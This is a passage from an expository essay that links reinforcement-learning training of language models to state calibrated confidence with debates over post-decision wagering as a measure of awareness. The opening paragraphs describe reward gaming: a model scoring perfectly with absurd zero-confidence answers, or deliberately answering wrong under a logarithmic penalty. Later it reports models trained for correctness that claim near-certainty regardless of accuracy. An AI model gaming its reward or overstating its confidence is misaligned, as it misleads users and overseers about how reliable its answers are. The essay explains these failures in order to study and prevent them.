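Without the reward for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with zero confidence. The best expected reward for an answer would be −*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that reward only calibration have this weakness.

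The squared gap also can't be replaced by just any measure that favours honest confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An absurd answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would earn more on average by being wrong on purpose.

*RL-ARC* (2026), a later method, also trains models by reinforcement learning to give calibrated confidence. It uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

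This kind of training is ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model produces an answer and a confidence and receives a single score for both. But reinforcement and supervision can teach a network the same thing. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains this for a system that chooses answer *a* with probability *pₐ* and uses that probability as its confidence. Its reward is *cₐ* − *pₐ*, where *cₐ* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer chosen with a probability of 0.7, the reward is therefore 0.3 if the answer is right and −0.7 if it is wrong.

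The standard learning rule multiplies the reward by the direction in which the connections would have to change to make the chosen answer more likely. With ∇ for that direction, the average change over all answers is

Σ *pₐ*(*cₐ* − *pₐ*)∇log *pₐ* = Σ (*cₐ* − *pₐ*)∇*pₐ* = −½∇Σ (*pₐ* − *cₐ*)².

The last sum is the Brier score, or squared error, over all the possible answers. So on average, the rule changes the connections in the same direction as supervised learning that reduces this error, but half as far. The changes in supervised learning are less noisy because it uses the right answer on every trial. Reinforcement learning is useful when that answer isn't available. For example, an office that sends a letter to the wrong department may find out that it was wrong, but not which department was right.

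### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained their models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the models often couldn't know the answer. They tested the models on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including sets on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

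The table gives the area under the type 2 ROC curve, where 0.5 means confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. It also gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

| Source of confidence | ROC area, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | ROC area, new questions | Calibration error, new questions |
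|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Model trained for correctness, prompted | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Model trained with the calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

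Without special training, the model's stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training for correctness removed even this small ability. The trained model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37, and 54% of the new questions, with a calibration error of 0.46. Both calibration errors are what the model would have had if it had claimed to be 100% sure every time, so it apparently learned to answer better and to claim near-certainty whatever the question.

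Yet on HotpotQA, the same model's answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other measure in the table, so the model had information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not reflect. The answer probabilities were badly calibrated because the model usually settled on an answer while reasoning and then assigned it a high probability when writing it down. For example, if the probabilities averaged 99% for right answers and 97% for wrong ones, a suitable threshold could still separate many of them.

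However, answer probabilities are not dependable. Their ROC area fell to 0.60 on the new questions. In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems, and the area was only 0.52 even on that kind of problem. A final answer that copies the result of a long calculation may have a high probability whether or not the calculation was right.

The model trained with the calibration reward answered 62% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, almost as many as the model trained only for correctness. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the other model. Most of this improvement could have come from lower confidence overall, since reporting 62% confidence on every answer would already give a Brier score of 0.24 and a calibration error of zero. Perfect calibration therefore doesn't require self-monitoring or consciousness.

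On the new questions, the trained model's ROC area was 0.68, almost the same as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but the overall level of confidence no longer matched its accuracy. One would expect this if a fairly general signal of accuracy carries over to new material but the threshold for high confidence does not. The mathematics experiment fits this explanation less well, because the ROC area also fell on new questions, from 0.67 to 0.60, while the calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.25.

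Before the mathematics training, Damani and colleagues also gave one model supervised training on examples of good reasoning about uncertainty, which a stronger model had written for 500 problems. This raised the ROC area to 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on new questions. But the model answered only 44% of the new questions correctly, compared with 51% without the examples.

### What the reward teaches

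The model trained with the calibration reward also received a prompt to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. The prompt helped, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained only for correctness, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the calibration reward to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the other model's 0.34.

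Other research on untrained self-assessment gives mixed results. Damani and colleagues cite Xiong and others, who found that language models are overconfident when they state their confidence. But Tian and others found that, in models trained on human preferences, stated confidence was better calibrated than answer probabilities. Asking a model to think longer about its uncertainty has improved calibration in some studies, though Mei and others found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident.

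None of these results shows that a model uses its own internal states to judge its answers. It could instead judge them from the text, as an outside reader would, by detecting steps that look doubtful. The classifier in the table allows a partial comparison with such a reader. It started as a copy of the original Qwen model and learned to judge whether solutions by the model trained for correctness were right, using only the question and the written solution.

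On HotpotQA, the outside reader did nearly as well as the model trained to judge itself (0.66 against 0.69). On mathematics, the outside reader did better (0.78 against 0.67), although the model also trained on examples of reasoning about uncertainty matched it. So on familiar material, the models that judged themselves had no clear advantage over the outside reader.

On new questions, the self-judging model trained on HotpotQA had a clear advantage (0.68 against 0.58). Damani and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning about uncertainty may help, that the model may have learned more robustly because its own performance kept changing during training, or that it may reuse internal representations from working out the answer. Only the last explanation would give the model information that an outside reader lacks, and the experiment can't separate it from the other two.

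### Probes and self-monitoring

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a network's internal activity. Damani and colleagues used a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the activities in the model's final layer and converts it into a probability that the model's answer is right. The model doesn't receive this probability, so training the probe doesn't change its answers.

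A probe is structurally very similar to a hidden-unit reader, but its output goes to the researchers instead of serving as the system's own bet. If an engineer connected the probe to the model so that the model withheld an answer whenever the predicted accuracy was low, the same calculation would become part of the system's self-monitoring.

A successful probe shows that the activity it reads contains information about accuracy. Orgad and colleagues, for example, found that models' internal activity carries information about errors that doesn't appear in their output. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. Orhan and Ma's frozen hidden layer carried information about reliability that the original network didn't need, and only the connections they trained later used it.

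An unsuccessful probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. On HotpotQA, the linear probe had an ROC area of only 0.55, although the same model's answer probabilities reached 0.72. The final layer may have contained information that a weighted sum couldn't extract, or the probe may have used activity from an unhelpful point in the answer.

Good stated confidence also isn't evidence that the model uses it for anything else. Damani and colleagues had their trained model answer each question several times, then weighted each answer's vote by the model's stated confidence. This gave more accurate final answers than counting every vote equally, but a separate procedure, rather than the model itself, collected the votes and chose the answer.

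To find out whether a model uses an internal signal of accuracy, researchers would have to change the signal without altering the rest of the processing. The signal would be part of the model's self-monitoring if this changed the model's stated confidence, or made it decline a question it would otherwise have answered, but left its preferred answer the same. The experiments that temporarily deactivated monkeys' frontal cortex used the same logic.

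## When a confidence measure is objective and when it is subjective

In 2009, Pasquali and colleagues proposed classifying measures of awareness by the mechanism behind a subject's bets. Researchers can alter an internal signal in an artificial network and, to a limited extent, in a monkey, but when they study awareness in people, they usually have only a record of answers and bets.

Pasquali and colleagues turned to mechanisms because wagering seemed to be both an objective and a subjective measure. It requires no introspection and people can learn to do it unconsciously, as with an objective measure, but it also involves a decision about a decision and is open to the same biases as a subjective measure. Confidence ratings are also hard to classify, since they sometimes follow accuracy so closely that they resemble another discrimination test. If measures of awareness differed only in how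 well they worked, researchers could hardly tell a slow or biased measure of one kind of awareness from a good measure of another. The psychologist Philip Merikle had suggested looking for qualitatively different effects of conscious and unconscious processes. Pasquali and colleagues thought this would not be enough, because every measure records behaviour, and they concluded that no measure is purely objective or purely subjective.

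### The argument of 2009

Their argument has five steps:

1. A subjective measure draws on what a person knows about her own mental states.
2. She can have such knowledge only through metarepresentations that lie outside the causal chain leading to her first-order answers.
3. When people get feedback on their bets, they can learn to bet advantageously without metarepresentations of this kind.
4. A measure that does not necessarily rely on such metarepresentations in a given experiment is objective in that experiment.
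5. Players of the Iowa Gambling Task got feedback on every bet, whereas GY and the grammar volunteers did not.

Pasquali and colleagues conclude that wagering is an objective measure in the gambling task and a subjective one in the other two. They think this explains why wagering has been so controversial.

These steps don't establish the conclusion about GY and the grammar volunteers. Without feedback during the test, they couldn't learn to bet as they went along, but they could still have bet without independent metarepresentations. A trained hidden-unit reader can bet without feedback, and so can a person who bases both her answer and her confidence on one signal. If a measure is objective whenever it *could* work without independent metarepresentations, almost every confidence measure is objective.

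We could avoid this result by asking which mechanism a person actually used, but then we couldn't tell from feedback alone whether the measure is objective or subjective. A player who understands the decks can bet based on that understanding and ignore what she learned from her earlier bets. Pasquali and colleagues accept that players became aware of the payoffs during the game.

Pasquali and colleagues made a weaker claim in 2010. In 2009 they had written that feedback makes wagering in the card game less suitable as a *subjective* measure of awareness, because good betting could emerge "without subjectivity". In 2010 they wrote only that feedback makes wagering less suitable as a measure of awareness, because good betting could emerge without awareness, and they no longer called wagering objective. This claim is much easier to defend, since it requires only that feedback offers a second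 explanation for good bets.

### Rival ways of drawing the line

Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007), in *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, used "objective" to describe the procedure, in which people stake money on their answers and never have to describe their experience. Persaud told Scientific American that confidence ratings force people to introspect, which is difficult, and only show whether they are "aware of their awareness". Christof Koch and Kerstin Preuschoff agreed in a commentary that wagering involves no introspection and leaves conscious states undisturbed. Koch also argued in Scientific American that making people examine their own consciousness disturbs what the experimenter wants to measure.

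But Persaud's objection to confidence ratings seems to apply to bets as well. His group regarded betting as a special type of decision, and Scientific American explained that successful gambling appears to require consciousness of one's performance. If so, a good bet also depends on awareness of what one knows.

The incentives don't make wagering a different kind of measure from a confidence rating either. If an experimenter relabelled the "£2" key "sure" and the "£1" key "guess" but paid out as before, the volunteer would be giving a confidence rating with the same incentives. The money may still make her more careful, which is a practical advantage. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the philosopher David Rosenthal considers wagering an indirect measure of the contents of consciousness, much like confidence judgements, even after researchers deal with the other objections to it.

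Anil Seth argued in 2008 that wagering measures metacognitive content rather than sensory consciousness. For example, a viewer might see a vivid flash but bet low because she is unsure which of two letters it contained. Another viewer might see nothing and bet high on a hunch. On Seth's view, wagering measures what people know about their own accuracy well, but it can't objectively measure something as subjective as experience. His point applies to all three of the 2007 experiments, with or without feedback.

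A fourth criterion is whether the measure is about the world or one's own mental states. Pasquali and colleagues adopted this distinction in 2010 and added causal independence. But the distinction alone, without any claim about mechanisms, is enough to classify the measures as their 2009 paper did. A player in the card game bets on whether a card will win, which is a fact about the card, while GY and the grammar volunteers bet on whether their own answers were right.

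The fourth criterion also requires some claim about where the information behind a bet comes from, though a less specific one than causal independence. A bystander with normal vision could bet on GY's answers and win nearly every time, because she could see the light and hear what he said. She would need no insight into his mind. So GY's bets are evidence of self-knowledge only if he bases them on his own mental states.

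### Learning about one's own states

The second step of the 2009 argument excludes self-knowledge that a person acquires through feedback on a single task. Yet people seem to learn about themselves this way. Suppose a woman with diabetes uses a meter to check her blood sugar whenever she feels odd. Over several months she learns which sensations go with low readings, until she can usually tell that her blood sugar is low without the meter. She learned this entirely from feedback, but her judgement is still about her own body.

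Pasquali and colleagues could reply that she may have learned only to eat something when she feels shaky. That is possible, and feedback alone doesn't guarantee anything more. But if she also postpones a drive, or tells her doctor that her sugar has been low all week, she has information about her state that she can use for several purposes. Re-description is supposed to provide such information, and a learned representation can provide it as well as a built-in one can. The hidden-unit reader supports the same conclusion, since training can turn its high-bet unit into an estimate of the first-order network's accuracy.

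Causal independence doesn't guarantee self-knowledge either. Early in training, the comparator could bet well using information from outside the first-order chain, but that information was about the stimulus.

The argument also fits poorly with the 2010 paper's account of child development, in which metarepresentations begin as products of feedback and gradually become independent of particular tasks. If confidence ratings count as objective whenever the metarepresentations behind them originated in feedback, an adult's ratings would still be objective. If the classification depends instead on whether those metarepresentations are now independent of the task, a person's ratings would change from objective to subjective as they grew up. Pasquali and colleagues could accept a gradual change, which would suit their view that no measure is pure, but they would then have to classify people's bets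 by degree and could no longer classify a whole task as objective or subjective.

### What behaviour can reveal about the origin of a bet

A betting record alone can't show how the bets arose, but researchers can learn more by changing the conditions.

Some evidence supports the claim that people can learn to gamble well without awareness. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* (Fleming and Dolan, 2010) cites an experiment in which people learned to respond profitably to stimuli they could not consciously detect. They were learning the value of stimuli, which is closer to learning about decks than to learning about one's own answers. The experiment makes unconscious betting in the card game plausible but does not show that it happened.

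An experimenter could remove the feedback on bets from the card game. Players might first choose 60 cards without betting, then bet on ten more that stay face down until the end, so that feedback on earlier bets could not influence any of the ten. A player who had learned which decks usually win would still use that knowledge to bet well. Her bets would remain an objective measure by the fourth criterion, but under the third and fifth steps of the 2009 argument there would no longer be a reason to call them objective.

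Pasquali and colleagues might appeal to another difference they mention. Players have to explore the decks before they can represent the payoffs, so any metarepresentations depend on that exploration. But the grammar volunteers also had to study strings before they knew anything about the grammar. If dependence on earlier learning makes a measure objective, wagering would be objective in the grammar task too.

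Even good bets on a new task, made before any feedback, would not show where the ability to bet well came from, because a reader trained on many tasks might do equally well.

### Metacognition without metarepresentation

The philosopher Joëlle Proust questions whether judging one's own performance requires metarepresentation at all. She distinguishes metacognition from attributing thoughts to someone. A person can think "Maria believes that the library closes early" without doing any task, and can apply the same concept of belief to her own mind. By contrast, someone searching for a forgotten name may feel close to recalling it and keep trying. The feeling comes from the search, perhaps from how easily parts of the name come to mind, and it can guide her even if she never thinks of herself as having a memory. Proust calls this procedural metacognition.

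If Proust is right, an animal or a young child could place good bets without representing its own mental states as mental states. The second step of the 2009 argument would then be wrong about what self-monitoring requires.

Much of this disagreement depends on how strictly "metarepresentation" is defined. The feeling of being about to recall a name might qualify in the broad sense used by Pasquali and colleagues, since it carries information about the state of a memory. Shea's argument that reward prediction errors are metarepresentations relies on a similarly broad sense. Neither the comparator nor the hidden-unit reader has metarepresentations in Proust's sense, because neither has a concept of knowledge or belief.

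Pasquali and colleagues could give up the word "subjective" and speak only of signals that form outside the first-order chain. But they also require attitude-explicit knowledge, in which a person represents *that* she knows or is guessing. Someone who merely feels uneasy about an answer may not represent this. If she doesn't, and bets low because of the feeling, her bet would not count as subjective by their standard. This seems too strict, since ordinary confidence ratings probably often rest on such feelings.

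### Fear of losing

Whatever the source of a person's confidence, her bets also depend on how she feels about winning and losing. Suppose that losing a sum matters *λ* times as much to her as winning it. If she thinks she is right with probability *p*, a stake of *s* is worth on average

*s*[*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*)].

The larger stake is better only when *p* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). For someone who dislikes losses twice as much as she likes gains, this threshold is 67%. If she is 60% sure of an answer, she will bet low, and an experimenter who treats low bets as guesses will conclude that she doesn't know that she knows the answer.

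In this simple version, the size of the high stake makes no difference. Fleming and Dolan used a more realistic version, in which each extra pound matters less than the one before, though this effect is weaker for losses than for gains. A gain of *V* pounds has a subjective value of *Vʳ*, and a loss of *V* pounds has a value of *−λVᵗ*, with *r* smaller than *t* and both between 0 and 1. As the high stake grows, the possible loss therefore grows faster in subjective value than the possible gain. For instance, if *r* is 0.6, *t* is 0.8, *λ* is 2 and the low stake is 50p, the person should choose a high stake of £1 only if she is more than 71% sure, and one of £10 only if she is more than 78% sure.

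Fleming and Dolan tested this on 13 people. In each trial, a string of letters appeared briefly before a mask covered it. Participants decided whether it was a word and then bet on their decision. The low stake was always 50p, and the high stake was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block. The researchers paid out on one randomly chosen trial from each block, so they could offer large stakes while any bet could still count.

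People distinguished words from non-words equally well at every stake. But as the high stake grew, they bet it less often after correct answers, even when the letters were easiest to see. A model with loss aversion fitted far better than one without it. Estimates of the loss-aversion parameter *λ* ranged from 1.94 to 4.53 and averaged 2.74.

Most of the change was in the criterion for betting high. But for the least visible strings, type 2 sensitivity also fell, from 0.91 with a £1 stake to 0.50 with a £10 stake. The model did not predict this. Perhaps large sums distracted people from monitoring their performance, but one might then expect their answers to get worse too, and they did not.

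Fleming and Dolan apply their result to GY, who bet high on 48% of his correct answers in the detection task. Persaud's group took this figure as evidence of unawareness because it was no better than 50%. Different stakes could have raised or lowered it without changing what GY saw. Persaud's group used bets to avoid the uncertainty of subjective reports, but bets evidently also depend on a criterion, which is how confident someone must be to bet high.

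### Designing the payoffs

An experimenter could try to compensate for fear of losing by changing the payoffs. Suppose that, compared with a low bet, a high bet wins *a* more after a right answer and loses *b* more after a wrong one. Leaving aside the curvature in Fleming and Dolan's model, a person should bet high when

*p* > *λb* / (*a* + *λb*).

The threshold is 50% when *a* is *λ* times *b*. For someone with the average *λ* of 2.74, the high bet would have to win an extra £2.74 for every extra £1 it could lose. No single set of payoffs would give everyone a 50% threshold. With these payoffs, the least loss-averse person in the experiment would have a threshold of about 41%, and the most loss-averse person about 62%.

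Payoffs can also create an apparent delay in the Iowa Gambling Task. Suppose a good deck wins on 70% of cards. If high and low bets simply win or lose their stakes, a player with a *λ* of 2.74 should bet high only when she is more than 73% sure of winning. She might learn the deck's exact odds and choose it every time, and still never bet high on it. With payoffs that put her threshold at 50%, she could start betting high as soon as she had good evidence about the deck. Her awareness would be the same in both games. Konstantinidis and Shanks (2014) gave their article on wagering in decisions under uncertainty the title *Don't bet on it!*

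In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Measure Awareness*, Ferraioli, Ventre and Aranyi identify rationality, attitude to risk and bias as factors that could make wagering ineffective. They formally study when it is possible to design payoffs that give people a reason to reveal what they know.

Dienes and Seth tried to remove the fear of losing from the grammar task. In their "no-loss gambling", a person bets either on her own answer or on a random process with known odds. The prize is the same for both bets, and she loses nothing if her bet fails. If the prize is worth *u* to her and the random process succeeds half the time, she compares *pu* with 0.5*u*. She should bet on her own answer whenever *p* is above one half, however she feels about losses.

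People classified the strings better than chance even when they were just as ready to bet on the random process as on their own answers. This is evidence of unconscious knowledge, and loss aversion can't explain it. A person might still prefer the random process for other reasons, perhaps because backing a wrong answer would embarrass her.

### Bets, ratings and reports of experience

Dienes and Seth also compared ordinary wagers with verbal confidence ratings. Wagers were no more sensitive to conscious knowledge than ratings, and people were less ready to indicate high confidence when they had to bet. Money seems to have made people more cautious in this experiment, whereas Persaud had argued that it would make them reveal knowledge they might otherwise withhold.

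Sandberg and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring consciousness*, added a third measure, the four-level scale of visual clarity that Overgaard's group had used with the patient GR. Timmermans and Cleeremans, who helped build the wagering networks, took part in this study. As Jimenez and colleagues report, people identified masked images and then used one of three four-point scales, which differed only in their instructions. Clarity ratings were most strongly related to performance, followed by confidence ratings and then wagers.

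The researchers considered the clarity scale the most exhaustive, meaning the best at detecting even slight awareness. Their explanation was that people do what experimenters ask of them, so someone who has to place a bet will think about the bet and report her experience only indirectly.

A measure of awareness can track performance too closely, though. If part of performance comes from unconscious knowledge, a measure that predicted performance completely would have to pick up some of that knowledge. A good measure should also be exclusive, responding only to conscious processing. The ranking therefore supports the clarity scale only if the scale's closer link with performance comes from awareness.

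The order of the questions matters too. In a later study by Michał Wierzchoń and colleagues, the clarity scale was the most exhaustive when people used it after identifying the image. When they gave their ratings first, confidence ratings did better. If clarity ratings reflected only what people saw, identifying the image first shouldn't improve them. They may therefore depend partly on how people judge their performance, as confidence ratings do.

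### When statistical tests disagree

In *Neuronal Network and Awareness Measures of Post-Decision Wagering Behavior*, Szczepanowski, Wierzchoń and Szulżycki (2017) used two statistical tests to decide whether bets showed awareness. Students saw a fearful or neutral face for 17 or 33 milliseconds before another face masked it. They decided whether the first face had been fearful and bet 1 or 2 Polish złoty on their answer. Of the 24 students in the analysis, half believed they could win real money, while the others bet imaginary money. This made no detectable difference to their bets, but with only 12 people in each group, a moderate effect could easily have been missed.

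The log-linear test compares two models of a student's bets. One assumes no link between accuracy and low bets, and the other allows a link. If *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the logarithms of how probable each model makes the data, the test calculates

*G*² = −2(*L*₀ − *L*₁).

If there were no link, *G*² would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of cases, so Szczepanowski and colleagues counted students above this value as aware. 21 of the 24 students were aware with the longer exposure and 14 with the shorter one. Because 14 out of 24 is not significantly different from half, they concluded that the students as a group were unaware at 17 milliseconds.

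That comparison is misleading because, if none of the students had been aware, only about one of the 24 should have passed the test by chance. Fourteen passed, which is strong evidence that many students' bets were related to their accuracy.

The second test, which used meta-*d*′, gave yet another result at 17 milliseconds. Meta-*d*′ averaged 0.57 for students betting real money and 0.49 for those betting imaginary money, but only the lower average was significantly above zero. Szczepanowski and colleagues therefore classified the imaginary-money group as aware and the real-money group as unaware. The published standard deviations are the same for both groups, which doesn't fit this result, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

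Szczepanowski and colleagues also trained a small network to predict each student's *G*² from the four combinations of bet and accuracy. It relied almost entirely on low bets, and correct and incorrect low bets had opposite effects. They see this as a reason to be cautious about wagering, because people may bet low whether or not they are aware. But the log-linear test already focuses on low bets, so we might expect a network that learns to reproduce its results to do the same.

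### One betting record and four verdicts

Suppose a woman has to say whether a faint flash appeared on the left or right of a screen. After each answer she bets £1 or £2 that it is correct, and then finds out whether it was. Her record over 100 trials is as follows.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| High bet | 50 | 10 |
| Low bet | 20 | 20 |

She was right on 83% of the trials where she bet high and on 50% of those where she bet low, which is chance level. Her bets clearly track her accuracy, and she doesn't seem to have had any knowledge of the answer when she bet low. The four criteria still lead to different conclusions.

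| Criterion | Relevant fact | Kind of measure | Conclusion about her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure and incentives | She staked money and described nothing | Objective measure of awareness | She was aware that many of her answers were right |
| Causal mechanism (2009) | Feedback could have taught her when to bet high | Objective measure of her knowledge | She may or may not have been aware of what she knew |
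| Subject matter | She bet on her own answers | Subjective | She could partly tell her right answers from her errors |
| Metacognitive content (Seth) | Her bets tracked accuracy, which is different from experience | Not a measure of sensory consciousness | She knew something about her accuracy, but may not have seen the flashes |

If the experimenter had given no feedback and she had placed the same bets, they would change from an objective measure to a subjective one, but only under the 2009 argument. If she had produced the same record by betting on cards, the measure would be objective under the subject-matter criterion, because her bets would be about the cards.

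Another test could show whether she was judging her answers or had only learned to bet high after bright flashes. On a few trials without feedback, the computer could enter the opposite of her answer and tell her so before she bets. After a bright flash, she would still bet high if she had only learned the link with brightness, but she would bet low if she was judging the answer, because she would be fairly sure that the entered answer was wrong. Even a low bet would not make the measure subjective by the 2009 argument, since she could have learned to judge answers through feedback.
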